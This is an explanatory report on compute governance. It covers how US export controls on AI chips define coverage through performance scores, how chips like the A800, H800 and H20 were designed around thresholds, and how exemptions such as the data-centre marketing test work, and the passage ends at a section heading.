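# General-Purpose and Specialised Hardware in Compute Governance: How Exemptions Work and What They Let Through

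## Chips, computing power and what an exemption is

Compute governance means steering AI development through rules on the hardware that provides computing power, or "compute". The United States restricts exports of AI chips to China. Other rules, some in force and some only proposed, require reports on very large computing clusters, put tariffs on chips or would tax data centres. Each rule has to define what it covers, because the kinds of processor that train frontier AI models also run games, hospital systems and online shops. An exemption is a provision that leaves some hardware, quantity or use outside a rule, or lets it pass on easier terms. How much an exemption matters depends on how useful the exempt hardware is for building AI.

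### How the chips differ

Most of the work in training or running a neural network is matrix multiplication. To get one output number, a processor multiplies a long list of inputs by a list of learned weights, pair by pair, and adds up the products. Any processor that can multiply and add can therefore run AI. A single layer of a network needs thousands of these sums, and they can be computed at the same time because none depends on another. Processors differ in how many multiplications they do at once and in how long they spend fetching the numbers.

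A CPU (central processing unit) is the general-purpose processor in every laptop and server. Google Cloud's *TPU architecture*, a technical guide to Google's own AI chips, describes how a CPU repeatedly loads values from memory, calculates, and writes the result back, with memory that is slow compared with the arithmetic. Modern CPUs reduce this bottleneck by handling several numbers per step, but they don't remove it. The advantage of the design is flexibility, since the same chip can do word processing, bank transactions or image recognition. CPUs can also run some AI models. AMD, which makes both CPUs and AI accelerators, claims sub-second responses from its current server CPUs on small and medium-sized models, and recommends GPUs for large ones.

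A GPU (graphics processing unit) began as a chip for drawing images, which also requires repeating the same small calculation on many points. It has thousands of arithmetic units, and Google Cloud puts its throughput on a typical training job at up to ten times that of a CPU. Consumer GPUs are the versions for gaming PCs. Nvidia's high-end RTX 5090 also carries 680 "Tensor Cores", blocks of circuitry for matrix arithmetic. Nvidia's description of the chip explains that they are there for games, so that the card can draw a frame at low resolution and have a neural network fill in the detail. A manufacturer therefore can't remove the AI circuitry from a gaming card without making the card worse for games.

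An AI accelerator is a chip designed mainly for matrix arithmetic, usually for data centres. Nvidia's H100 is one, although it is technically still a GPU, and Nvidia also advertises it for genome sequencing and protein alignment. Google's TPU is more specialised. It is an ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit), a chip designed for one kind of job, and cannot run a word processor. Its core is a grid of multipliers, 256 by 256 in recent versions, in which each unit passes its result directly to its neighbour without accessing memory until the whole multiplication is done.

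### Four properties that matter

A chip's arithmetic speed, measured in operations per second, determines how long a training run takes when nothing else slows it down. This speed depends on how many bits each number has. The H100 does about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and twice that on 8-bit ones. AI works well with short numbers, while many scientific simulations need 64 bits. Sellers often quote a doubled figure that assumes the chip can skip zeros ("sparsity"), but the table below uses the undoubled one.

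A chip's memory limits the size of the model it can hold. A model with 70 billion weights at 16 bits each takes up 140 gigabytes, so holding it requires at least two H100s or five RTX 5090s.

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip reads its memory. To generate each token (a word or part of a word) for a single user, the chip has to read all the weights of a typical language model once. An RTX 5090 could read the weights of a 30-gigabyte model at most about 60 times per second, and an H100 about 110 times, however fast their arithmetic is.

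Interconnect is the link between chips. Large training runs split the work over thousands of chips that constantly exchange intermediate results, and a slow link leaves them idle. An H100 has a dedicated link, NVLink, that carries 900 gigabytes per second. The RTX 5090 has only the standard PCIe connection to the rest of the computer. *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 32GB*, a product page from the workstation builder Puget Systems, lists the card's multi-GPU technology as "Not Available".

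| Chip | Arithmetic (trillion operations per second) | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Link to other chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server CPU | 2.7, weighted, 64-bit (AMD EPYC 9555) | 1.5 TB (Nvidia Vera) | 1.2 TB/s (Nvidia Vera) | Ordinary server network |
| Gaming card (Nvidia RTX 5090) | 419, 8-bit | 32 GB | 1.8 TB/s | PCIe, 128 GB/s |
| Nvidia H100 SXM | 1,979, 8-bit | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | NVLink, 900 GB/s |
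| Nvidia Rubin (preliminary) | 17,500, 8-bit | 288 GB | 22 TB/s | NVLink, 3,600 GB/s |

The 2.7 figure in the CPU row is one AMD (2026) publishes for export paperwork, and it counts 64-bit arithmetic with a weighting that reduces the total. The closest H100 figure is 67 trillion 64-bit operations, though even that comparison overstates the H100's advantage. The memory figures in the row are for a different CPU, Vera, which Nvidia designed for AI data centres. Intel also publishes export metrics for its ordinary processors, under US rules that date back to the 2000s, so governments were measuring general-purpose chips for export control long before language models became a concern.

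The gaming card has about a fifth of an H100's arithmetic speed, just over half its memory bandwidth and a seventh of its link speed. Its performance is closest to the H100's when running a model that fits in its own memory, and furthest behind when training across many chips. A rule based only on arithmetic speed does not account for that difference.

Nvidia's Rubin chip, which the company is now bringing into full production, shows how far specialisation has gone. It is almost nine times as fast as the H100 at 8-bit arithmetic, but slightly slower at 64-bit arithmetic outside the matrix units, with 33 trillion operations per second against the H100's 34 trillion.

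### Why regulators use hardware, and why some want to use it sparingly

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) made the first full case for governing AI through computing power in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that data and algorithms are easy to copy and share and can't be reliably recalled once released, whereas a chip is a physical object that only one user can use at a time. They name four properties that make computing power governable.

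Computing power is detectable, because a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling and the building that houses it needs permits and power lines. It is excludable, because whoever holds the chips can disconnect a user, and quantifiable, because officials can count chips and read their specifications. Its supply chain is also concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds, and Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre GPU design.

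The first of these is weaker than it sounds. Sastry and colleagues concede that a satellite image of a data centre doesn't show whether the machines inside are training a model or hosting websites. Concentration could fade. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments should preserve it through export controls on chipmaking equipment, so that they have fewer factories to monitor.

The same 2024 paper also argues for exemptions. The first guardrail it lists is to leave small-scale AI computing and non-AI computing alone, for reasons of both practicality and liberty. People use computers in their private lives, so monitoring all computation would amount to monitoring people. The digital economy made up about a tenth of US output, and much of its growth came from people being able to run programs without permission. Giving any government control over all computing power would also be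 dangerous.

This depends on AI hardware being uncommon. By the paper's estimate, high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 1 per cent of all high-end chips produced in 2022, and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, singled out training runs of 10^26 operations. Sastry and colleagues estimate that renting that much computing power would cost at least $100 million. This figure is cautious, because their stated assumptions ($5.60 per hour for an H100 working at 30 per cent of its peak) give roughly $520 million. Gamers and university labs spend far less than either amount.

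Heim, one of the paper's lead authors, soon extended the argument from chips to models. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that the number of operations used in training is currently the best available measure for identifying the general-purpose models that deserve a regulator's attention.

In their 2024 paper, Sastry and colleagues acknowledge two serious objections to a narrow scope. The first is that some dangerous models may be small. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train. At the rental rates above, 10^23 operations cost about half a million dollars, which a well-funded lab can pay. The 2023 order addressed this concern with a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained on biological sequences, but Sastry and colleagues accept that hardware rules will never reliably cover low-compute models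 and that other policies must do so.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) offers a partial answer by arguing that whoever has the most computing power will keep the most capable systems and can use them to build defences, so it is probably enough to govern the frontier as it moves. This works if defences keep pace with threats, but they might not for a pathogen designed on cheap hardware.

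The other objection is that consumer and data-centre hardware may grow harder to tell apart. It is physically possible to train a large model on gaming GPUs, either in a dedicated cluster or spread over many homes. The 2025 work on hardware guarantees considers training across homes unlikely ever to be feasible, which seems right given the link speeds in the table. But *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, concludes that a group with enough resources could manage the engineering obstacles to using a dedicated cluster. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) repeats the case for governing AI through chips but adds that the types of computing power usable for AI could change. The argument for exempting consumer hardware therefore depends on what that hardware can do, and needs checking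 as it changes.

### Five ways to exempt

The most direct method is to exempt chips that perform below a set threshold. The US control list entry for AI chips, ECCN 3A090, works mainly this way, using a score that combines speed and bit length. Anyone with a chip's data sheet can check whether it is exempt, which is a large advantage at a border, but designers can also make chips that score just below the threshold.

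An exemption by intended market depends on what the seller made the chip for. Under US rules, high-end gaming cards qualify for easier terms because they are not "designed or marketed for use in data centers". This protects gamers even when their cards become very fast, but a buyer can still put a gaming card in a data centre.

A quantity exemption lets small amounts through, on the theory that a hundred chips can't do what a hundred thousand can. This fits the economics of frontier training well, but someone has to add up the chips a buyer already has, including those bought through subsidiaries and associates.

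An end-use exemption depends on what the hardware will be used for, so the same server might be exempt for use in a hospital but not in a military lab. This is in principle the most precise of the five exemptions, since use is what people care about, but it is hard to check after the sale. Sastry and colleagues observe that export controls target whole countries and organisations partly because governments cannot reliably monitor how the chips are used, and that harmless research is restricted as a result. *The Closing Window* calls for research into mechanisms that could distinguish training from the everyday running of finished models.

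The last kind of exemption relies on a technical limit inside the chip. In one proposal from the 2024 paper, chips would communicate at full speed within a pre-authorised group and very slowly with anything outside it. This would slow down a giant cluster but not a small group. Gamers would be unaffected because games don't benefit from thousands of linked GPUs. The right speed limit is still an open research question, and the exemption is only as reliable as the mechanism that enforces the limit.

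### Gaps, smuggling and the two errors

People often confuse two ways that computing power escapes a rule. A lawful gap is compute that the rule doesn't cover as written, such as chips just under the threshold, which a company can buy without breaking the law. Diversion is compute that the rule does cover but that reaches a forbidden user through smuggling or false declarations. A government has to rewrite the rule to close a lawful gap, since adding customs officers won't stop legal purchases. Reducing diversion takes inspectors, tracking and penalties, and redrafting the threshold does little to help.

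Closing a legal gap can push buyers into smuggling. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the October 2023 update to ECCN 3A090 appears to have covered the relevant chips, after which widespread smuggling replaced legal circumvention. That is a drafting success, but whether it reduced the amount of compute that arrived depends on how much harder it is to smuggle chips than to buy them legally. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that export controls assume several abilities they don't themselves provide, including detecting diversion through third countries and stopping buyers from pooling weaker chips or renting equivalent power in the cloud. Pooling weaker chips is legal, and whether cloud rental is legal depends on whether the rule covers remote access.

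Any line can also be "too loose" and miss compute that matters, or "too strict" and burden compute that doesn't. Sastry and colleagues, who use these terms, recommend a review at least every year because a line that was right can become wrong in either way. Nvidia's gaming cards are an example. In 16-bit matrix arithmetic, the RTX 3090 of 2020 reached 71 trillion operations per second, the RTX 4090 of 2022 reached 165 trillion and the RTX 5090 of 2025 reached about 210 trillion. A rule with its line at 200 trillion would have spared every gaming card in 2022 and caught the best one three years later, although people were still buying it to play games. If the regulator then raised the line to spare the new card, older data-centre chips might fall below it.

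Moving the line reduces one error but increases the other. Reducing both requires better information about where chips go, or hardware that is easier to tell apart. IAPS suggests that manufacturers make consumer GPUs more clearly distinct from data-centre ones. Manufacturers have a commercial reason to do this, because a gaming card that handles large AI jobs poorly pushes companies towards the more expensive data-centre chips. That incentive could reverse if gaming cards became the only chips manufacturers were allowed to sell to China's AI market.

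## Dividing chips by measured performance

The United States has used several metrics to set performance thresholds since the 1990s. Officials also had to keep raising the thresholds because ordinary computers kept exceeding them.

### MTOPS and Adjusted Peak Performance

In the 1990s, export controls measured computer performance in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Exporters used a computer's design to calculate its maximum speed, adjusted the result for the length of the numbers it processed, and compared it with a limit that depended on the destination. In 1999 the limit for about fifty countries, including China, Russia and India, was 2,000 MTOPS. Selling a faster computer to a military buyer required a licence, and selling one to a civilian buyer required advance notice to the government. That August, Apple launched the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer for offices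 and homes that exceeded the limit. Apple advertised this on television, showing the machine surrounded by tanks.

President Clinton had already announced a rise to 6,500 MTOPS, which took effect in January 2000. The limit was 85,000 a year later and 190,000 in early 2002, which is 95 times the limit that had covered the Power Mac. In December 2000 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that the whole system was ineffective. Its main objection was that the rules applied to one computer at a time, so a buyer could link many slower ones into a cluster that exceeded the limit. Every per-chip threshold since then has had the same weakness.

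The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes export controls, replaced MTOPS in 2006 with Adjusted Peak Performance. This measure counts only arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or more and multiplies the total by 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a long row of numbers, and by 0.3 for all other processors. The first limit was 0.75 "weighted teraflops" for a whole computer, and it has since risen to 70. The AMD server CPU in the table above scores 2.7 by itself.

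Adjusted Peak Performance works well for weapons simulation but is nearly useless for AI, which uses low-precision numbers. Nvidia's Rubin would score no better on it than the much older H100. The US therefore needed a different measure when it wanted to control AI chips in 2022.

### How the present score works

The score is called total processing performance, or TPP. It starts from the basic step of matrix multiplication, one multiplication and one addition. "MacTOPS" is the number of these multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions, that the chip could do per second at best. The formula is:

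TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

The factor of 2 follows the industry convention of counting the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. Data sheets normally include it in the advertised speed, so the score is the advertised operations per second multiplied by the number of bits. Advertised figures that assume the chip can skip zeros don't count. If a chip has several modes with different scores, the highest one applies.

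The H100 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. Its 16-bit speed is half as high, but the numbers are twice as long, so the TPP is the same. The formula includes bit length because a multiplier for 16-bit numbers can usually be split into two for 8-bit numbers. Without that correction, a chip would seem to double in power whenever its maker quoted a shorter format. The remote-access rule of November 2026 uses the same unit, with a limit of 12 million TPP. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this equals about 750 H100s, or 16,000 TPP each, which is close to the 15,800 calculated above.

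The calculation is easier to get wrong for a gaming card. Nvidia advertises the RTX 5090 at 3,352 trillion AI operations per second, but that figure is for 4-bit numbers and assumes the card skips zeros. The real speed is half that, 1,676 trillion, and multiplying by 4 gives a TPP of about 6,700. The table above lists the card at 419 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of only 3,352. Both results are correct, because the 8-bit speed in the table applies when the card keeps its running total in 32 bits, and the card is twice as fast with a 16-bit total. The choice of mode therefore determines whether the card exceeds the main threshold of 4,800.

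A second score, performance density, is the TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The area includes only logic circuits with non-planar transistors, which stand up from the silicon instead of lying flat in it. Nearly all advanced chips have them. The H100's area is 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is about 19.4.

The control list entry for AI chips, ECCN 3A090, combines the two scores. Its stricter tier, 3A090.a, covers chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, as well as chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density of at least 5.92. The milder tier, 3A090.b, covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92. It also covers chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China’s Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*. Chips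 in the milder tier could qualify for License Exception NAC ("Notified Advanced Computing"), which lets a seller export after notifying BIS instead of obtaining a full licence.

The density threshold is meant to stop designers from avoiding the TPP limit by splitting a chip into smaller ones. Suppose a designer cuts an H100 into four equal pieces. Each piece has a TPP of about 3,960, which is under 4,800, and a buyer can use four of them together. But each piece also has a quarter of the area, so its density is still 19.4 and 3A090.a covers it. To sell a chip with a TPP just under 4,800 outside that tier, the designer would have to spread it over more than 811 square millimetres, close to the maximum of about 858 that current lithography machines can print in one exposure. That chip would have less than a third of an H100's speed.

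| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Memory bandwidth | Link to other chips | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 2.0 TB/s | 600 GB/s | Covered | Covered |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 2.0 TB/s | 400 GB/s | Free | Covered |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 3.35 TB/s | 900 GB/s | Covered | Covered |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 3.35 TB/s | 400 GB/s | Free | Covered |
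| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4.0 TB/s | 900 GB/s | Free | Free |
| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 4.8 TB/s | 900 GB/s | Covered | Covered |
| RTX 5090 | 6,704 | 8.9 | 1.8 TB/s | 128 GB/s | Free | Covered, on easier terms |

The last two columns apply each rule's thresholds to every chip listed, including those released after the rule. Nvidia's A100, in the first row, was the standard chip for AI training in 2020. It scores 4,992 with a density of 6.0, just above the thresholds of 4,800 and 5.92. Officials seem to have picked a chip they wanted to stop and then set thresholds that it would exceed.

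### The link-speed test of 2022 and the chips built under it

The original rule of October 2022 covered a chip if its speed multiplied by bit length came to 4,800 or more and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The idea behind the second condition was sensible, because a chip with slow links should be less useful for training frontier models, and other customers could go on buying it.

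But a chip had to meet both conditions to be covered, so a manufacturer could avoid the rule by designing a chip that failed one. Within weeks Nvidia was offering the A800, an A100 with its link cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 followed in 2023, with the H100's link cut from 900 to 400. Both performed the arithmetic that AI uses as fast as the originals, and Chinese companies could buy them legally until the rule changed.

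There is also good evidence that the gap mattered. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained V3, the base for its reasoning model R1, on 2,048 H800s in about 2.8 million chip-hours, or roughly two months. Its engineers compensated for the slow links in software. They set aside 20 of the 132 processing blocks on each chip to manage communication, and arranged the work so that data moved while the other blocks calculated. By that count, the restriction tied up about 15% of each chip's processing blocks, but it didn't prevent DeepSeek from training a strong model.

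BIS dropped the link test in October 2023. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* describes the change as a switch from interconnect speed to performance density, with a "grey zone" of weaker chips that require prior notification. BIS (2023) also replaced four paragraphs of the entry with two simpler ones. More importantly, the new text covers a chip if it meets any one of the conditions, so chipmakers can no longer avoid the controls by slowing down a single feature, unless that feature is arithmetic.

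The current score, total processing performance (TPP), does not measure the links between chips. An H800 and an H100 get the same TPP, although the H100's faster links make it better for a big training run. Leaving links out is probably the right choice for a rule meant to leave few gaps, but it means the rule can't give easier terms to a fast chip that would perform poorly in a cluster.

### The H20

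Nvidia responded to the 2023 rule with the H20. *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) describes it as a chip specially designed to meet the US limits. Its TPP of 2,368 is just below the 2,400 threshold for one part of 3A090.b, and its density of 2.9 is just below the 3.2 threshold for the other. Nvidia reached these figures by taking a chip the size of an H100 and leaving much of its arithmetic circuitry switched off, which keeps density low because the unused area still counts in the calculation.

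The company had no reason to cut anything else. The H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory against the H100's 80, reads it at 4.0 terabytes per second against 3.35, and keeps the full 900-gigabyte-per-second link. A hundred H20s match about 15 H100s on work limited by arithmetic, such as most training, but about 119 when generating text for a single user, which is limited by memory bandwidth. With the 30-gigabyte model from the earlier example, an H20 could read all the weights about 133 times per second, compared with 110 for an H100.

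Developers train reasoning models partly by having them attempt many problems and rewarding the successes, and much of that work is text generation. A chip that is good at generation is therefore useful for developing advanced models as well as serving them. The October 2023 update covered the chips that were relevant to training in 2023, but the H20 counts against the broader claim in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that the update covered the relevant chips.

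In April 2025 the Trump administration halted H20 sales by telling Nvidia directly that it now needed a licence, without changing the thresholds. Nvidia told investors that the requirement also applied to any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. So for a while the administration used a private notice to control the two properties missing from the published score. Nvidia still reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales for the quarter that ended that month. Three months later, as Becher recounts, the administration reversed the decision.

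Even a blacklisted buyer may still be able to get chips that fall below the performance threshold. In November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, a Singaporean company under investigation on suspicion of smuggling Nvidia chips to China, to its Entity List. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* explains that the listing lacks a designation called Footnote 4, which extends such a ban to many goods made abroad with US technology. A separate rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made, but a weaker chip from a Taiwanese factory might fall under neither that rule nor the listing.

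### The review rule of January 2026

Applications to export chips above the line to China faced a "presumption of denial", meaning that officials would refuse them unless there was a strong reason not to. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed this from 15 January 2026 for a middle band of chips, which officials now judge case by case. These chips remain on the control list and sellers still need a licence, so the rule is an exemption only in the loose sense that applications for some hardware are reviewed on easier terms.

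A chip belongs to the band if its TPP is below 21,000 and its "total DRAM bandwidth" is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. DRAM is the ordinary kind of working memory, including the fast stacks packaged with AI chips. The rule names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, and its TPP of 15,832 and bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second are well below both limits. The MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000, only just qualifies. Rubin has a TPP of at least 140,000 and remains subject to the presumption of denial. Again the limits look as though someone drew them around a particular product, this time to let it in. Still, the bandwidth limit fixes a real omission, because it would keep a successor to the H20 with modest arithmetic performance and very fast memory out of the band.

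Besides meeting the performance condition, the chip must have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out. The exporter must certify that the sale won't delay US customers' orders or take factory capacity away from chips meant for them. The rule excludes military users, and the buyer must have procedures to keep them from using the chips remotely. The easier terms apply only to exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. Exports of the same chip to China from a third country, or to a Chinese company's data centre elsewhere, still face the presumption of denial.

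The quantity cap limits exports to China and Macau to 50 per cent of what US customers have received of the same product. The legal text measures this in total TPP, which for a single model is equivalent to counting chips. The total runs from the day the product first shipped, so the cap becomes less restrictive as a popular chip gets older. If US customers had bought a million of some chip, half a million could go to China, even if most of those US purchases were two years old and the customers had since moved to better chips.

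An independent laboratory must confirm the chip's specifications before export. It must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there, and have no financial stake in the deal beyond its fee. The lab may test a sample that it selects from each shipment. This testing is useful because the system otherwise relies on the manufacturer's own figures. It can show whether a chip is faster than its paperwork states, but not where the chip goes afterwards.

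Licensing records released by the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 19 November 2026 show how many chips the rule let through. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that companies had asked to send 3.4 million chips and that BIS approved 879,868, including 150,000 for Tencent and its subsidiaries and 75,000 for Alibaba. An H200 does as much arithmetic as an H100, and an MI325X does more, so the approvals amount to at least about 880,000 H100-equivalents, enough to fill about 44 clusters of the 20,000-chip size mentioned earlier.

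Approval doesn't mean the chips were delivered, though. The records are marked "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Libnanews' *Nvidia et la Chine* (2026) adds that they run only to 11 May and include some re-exports and transfers within a country, so the total isn't a count of chips leaving the United States. In July, the responsible US official told Congress that only a very small quantity had arrived, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026).

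By then the main obstacle was Beijing, which restricts imports to promote Chinese chips. The first deliveries came in August under Chinese import licences, but each buyer had to keep most of its US-approved allowance outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter to 25 October. Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter (cited in Financial Express, 2026, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*). These figures are hard to reconcile, because $2.4 billion buys fewer than 100,000 chips at a roughly guessed price of $25,000 to $30,000 each. Either most of the chips in Hong Kong aren't included in that quarter's sales or the 600,000 figure is too high.

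On 17 November Nvidia said it was no longer shipping these chips to China but gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The January policy still appears to be in force in early December 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) doesn't list the 3A090 thresholds or the January ceilings among the changes made by the rule of 19 November, and Libnanews treated the case-by-case review as current in December. The policy may not last, since Zengerle and Lewis, in *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia fuels Washington fight over China's chip access*, describe strong pressure in Congress to tighten the restrictions.

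Some of that pressure concerns the conditions. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026) reports on a committee summary of testimony by Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter. According to the summary, the Commerce Department shared its proposed conditions with Nvidia in early 2026, Nvidia collected edits from Alibaba and ByteDance, and Teter presented the Chinese companies' position to US agencies. It is unclear whether the department accepted any of the edits. The article also cites a Reuters report that a Chinese university with close military ties bought H200s in October despite being on a US blacklist. If the report is true, the purchase was diversion, which the conditions already prohibit, and a lower TPP ceiling would help only if it excluded the H200 entirely.

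### Chips the score wasn't built for

TPP works well for GPUs and similar accelerators because their makers publish the figure the formula uses. It is harder to apply to other designs.

Intel's recent Xeon processors are ordinary server CPUs, but they include matrix units that let each core do 2,048 8-bit operations per clock cycle. The Xeon 6980P has 128 cores. At its base speed of 2.0 gigahertz, that makes 524 trillion operations per second and a TPP of about 4,200. With all cores boosted to 3.2 gigahertz, the TPP is about 6,700, the same as an RTX 5090's. These figures are calculated from published specifications and are not Intel's or BIS's classification of the chip. By this calculation, a general-purpose processor can now fall on either side of 4,800 depending on which clock speed is used. In practice, the 6980P is a poor substitute for an accelerator, because its memory bandwidth is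 at most about 0.85 terabytes per second, a quarter of the H100's, and heavy matrix work tends to lower its clock speed. Unlike a gaming card, it can't be exempted under the data-centre marketing test, because it is made for data centres.

Field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs) are difficult for another reason. Customers configure the circuits after buying the chip, so its peak speed depends on what they build. Some models have fixed blocks of multipliers that one can count. Intel's Stratix 10 NX, for example, offers 143 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 1,144, which is under every threshold. But customers can also build multipliers out of the general-purpose logic, in any number format, so there is no single maximum to report. The 2022 rule had a separate paragraph for bare arithmetic units of this kind, but the simplification removed it. This matters little for now, because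 FPGAs are far behind accelerators in raw speed.

The hardest case for the new bandwidth ceiling is a chip that avoids DRAM. The US company Groq designed an inference chip (one for running finished models) that keeps its data in 230 megabytes of on-chip memory, called SRAM. It does 750 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 6,000 and 3A090.a covers it. But the January definition of bandwidth includes only traffic between the chip and separate DRAM chips, so under a literal reading the Groq chip has a bandwidth of zero. Its actual bandwidth is about 80 terabytes per second, 24 times the H100's and more than 12 times the ceiling. A faster chip of the same type could have a TPP of 20,000 and still count as having no bandwidth. It would qualify for case-by-case review, provided it was already on sale when the rule came out.

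This gap is smaller than it looks, because a model with 70 billion weights at 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. It needs more than 300 such chips working together, so performance depends on how fast they can exchange data. Interconnect bandwidth is the one property that the 2022 rule relied on too heavily, but neither of the current tests limits it. Applicants under the January rule only have to report it.

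### How thresholds age

In March 2025 Nvidia released the RTX 5070, a mid-range gaming card with a list price of $549. Its TPP of about 1,980 and performance density of about 7.5 exceed both of the limits that together place a chip in 3A090.a, the tier meant for the most advanced AI chips. Only the exemption for chips not designed or marketed for data centres keeps it out of that tier. Less than 18 months after BIS set the limits, they no longer separated AI accelerators from consumer goods.

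Chipmakers and their customers expected problems like this. In the comments that BIS (2023) summarises, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that the 2022 controls would affect basic US products and that foreign manufacturers, including Chinese ones, would take over the sales. Another commenter predicted that small firms would "over-comply" and turn down legal business because they couldn't follow the rules. In its comments of April 2024, the Semiconductor Industry Association, the trade body of US chipmakers, asked for carefully tailored controls and argued that foreign customers, who account for 75 per cent of US chip sales, pay for the research that keeps American companies ahead (SIA 2024). In July it put the share at more than 80 per cent (SIA 2024). The argument is self-interested, but the history of MTOPS supports it, because a fixed threshold in a fast-moving industry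 will eventually catch desktop computers.

The best argument for a fixed threshold is that it is predictable. Designing a chip takes years, and a company that knows the limit can plan around it. A rule against chips that are "useful for frontier AI" would leave designers guessing. BIS (2023) made a similar point when it simplified the calculation in response to complaints about complexity. But predictability depends on the government keeping to its numbers. The H20 complied with every published threshold when Nvidia lost permission to sell it, so designers could no longer assume that a chip below the limit would stay legal to sell.

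People also disagree about what the threshold is for. If the danger comes from a fixed amount of computing power, such as enough to train a model that can help design a weapon, the threshold shouldn't rise just because gaming cards have got faster. There would even be a case for lowering it, since better training methods get more out of the same chips. If the aim is to keep a rival some distance behind the frontier, the threshold should rise with the frontier. The January 2026 ceilings make sense only on the second view, because an H200 is as capable as it was when BIS refused to license it for China.

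A rule can also schedule increases in its threshold. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) tells chip factories, which often can't verify the TPP of a customer's design, to presume that an advanced logic chip belongs in 3A090.a unless one of several tests shows otherwise. One test is a transistor count, which a packaging company can estimate for itself. The limit was 30 billion at first, and for chips without high-bandwidth memory it was to rise to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. The November 2026 rule has since narrowed these ways of rebutting the presumption for some designers, depending on where they or their parent companies are based. A dated schedule could also be applied to TPP. It would give industry predictability and spare some ordinary products, but BIS would have to guess years ahead how fast ordinary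 products will improve, and in the MTOPS years the government kept guessing too low.

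## The exemption for chips not designed or marketed for data centres

Note 2 to ECCN 3A090 keeps the RTX 5070 out of the strictest tier of the US control list. The exemption depends on a chip's intended market as well as its speed, and it is the clearest line in current law between general-purpose and specialised hardware.

### What Note 2 exempts

BIS added the note in October 2023, in the same rule that dropped the link-speed test. A chip benefits if its maker neither designed nor marketed it for data centres, and how much it benefits depends on its TPP.

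| | TPP below 4,800 | TPP of 4,800 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Neither designed nor marketed for data centres | Outside 3A090, whatever its density | In 3A090.a, but a licence exception may apply |
| Designed or marketed for data centres | In 3A090.a or 3A090.b if it meets their limits; a licence exception may apply only to 3A090.b | In 3A090.a, with a full licence |

In the top left case, the chip drops to 3A991.p, a much milder entry that requires no licence for most sales to ordinary Chinese customers. In the top right case, the chip stays in the same tier as the H100, but the seller has an easier route than a full licence.

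The note allows chip designers much higher performance. A data-centre chip of 750 square millimetres, the size of the RTX 5090's, must have a TPP below 2,400 to avoid both tiers, and one of 300 square millimetres must stay below 1,600. A gaming chip of either size can have a TPP of up to 4,800.

A chip loses the exemption if it is either designed or marketed for data centres. A chip designed for games but advertised for data centres would lose it. So would a chip designed for data centres but sold for gaming, provided officials could prove that its engineers had intended it for data centres.

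### License Exception NAC

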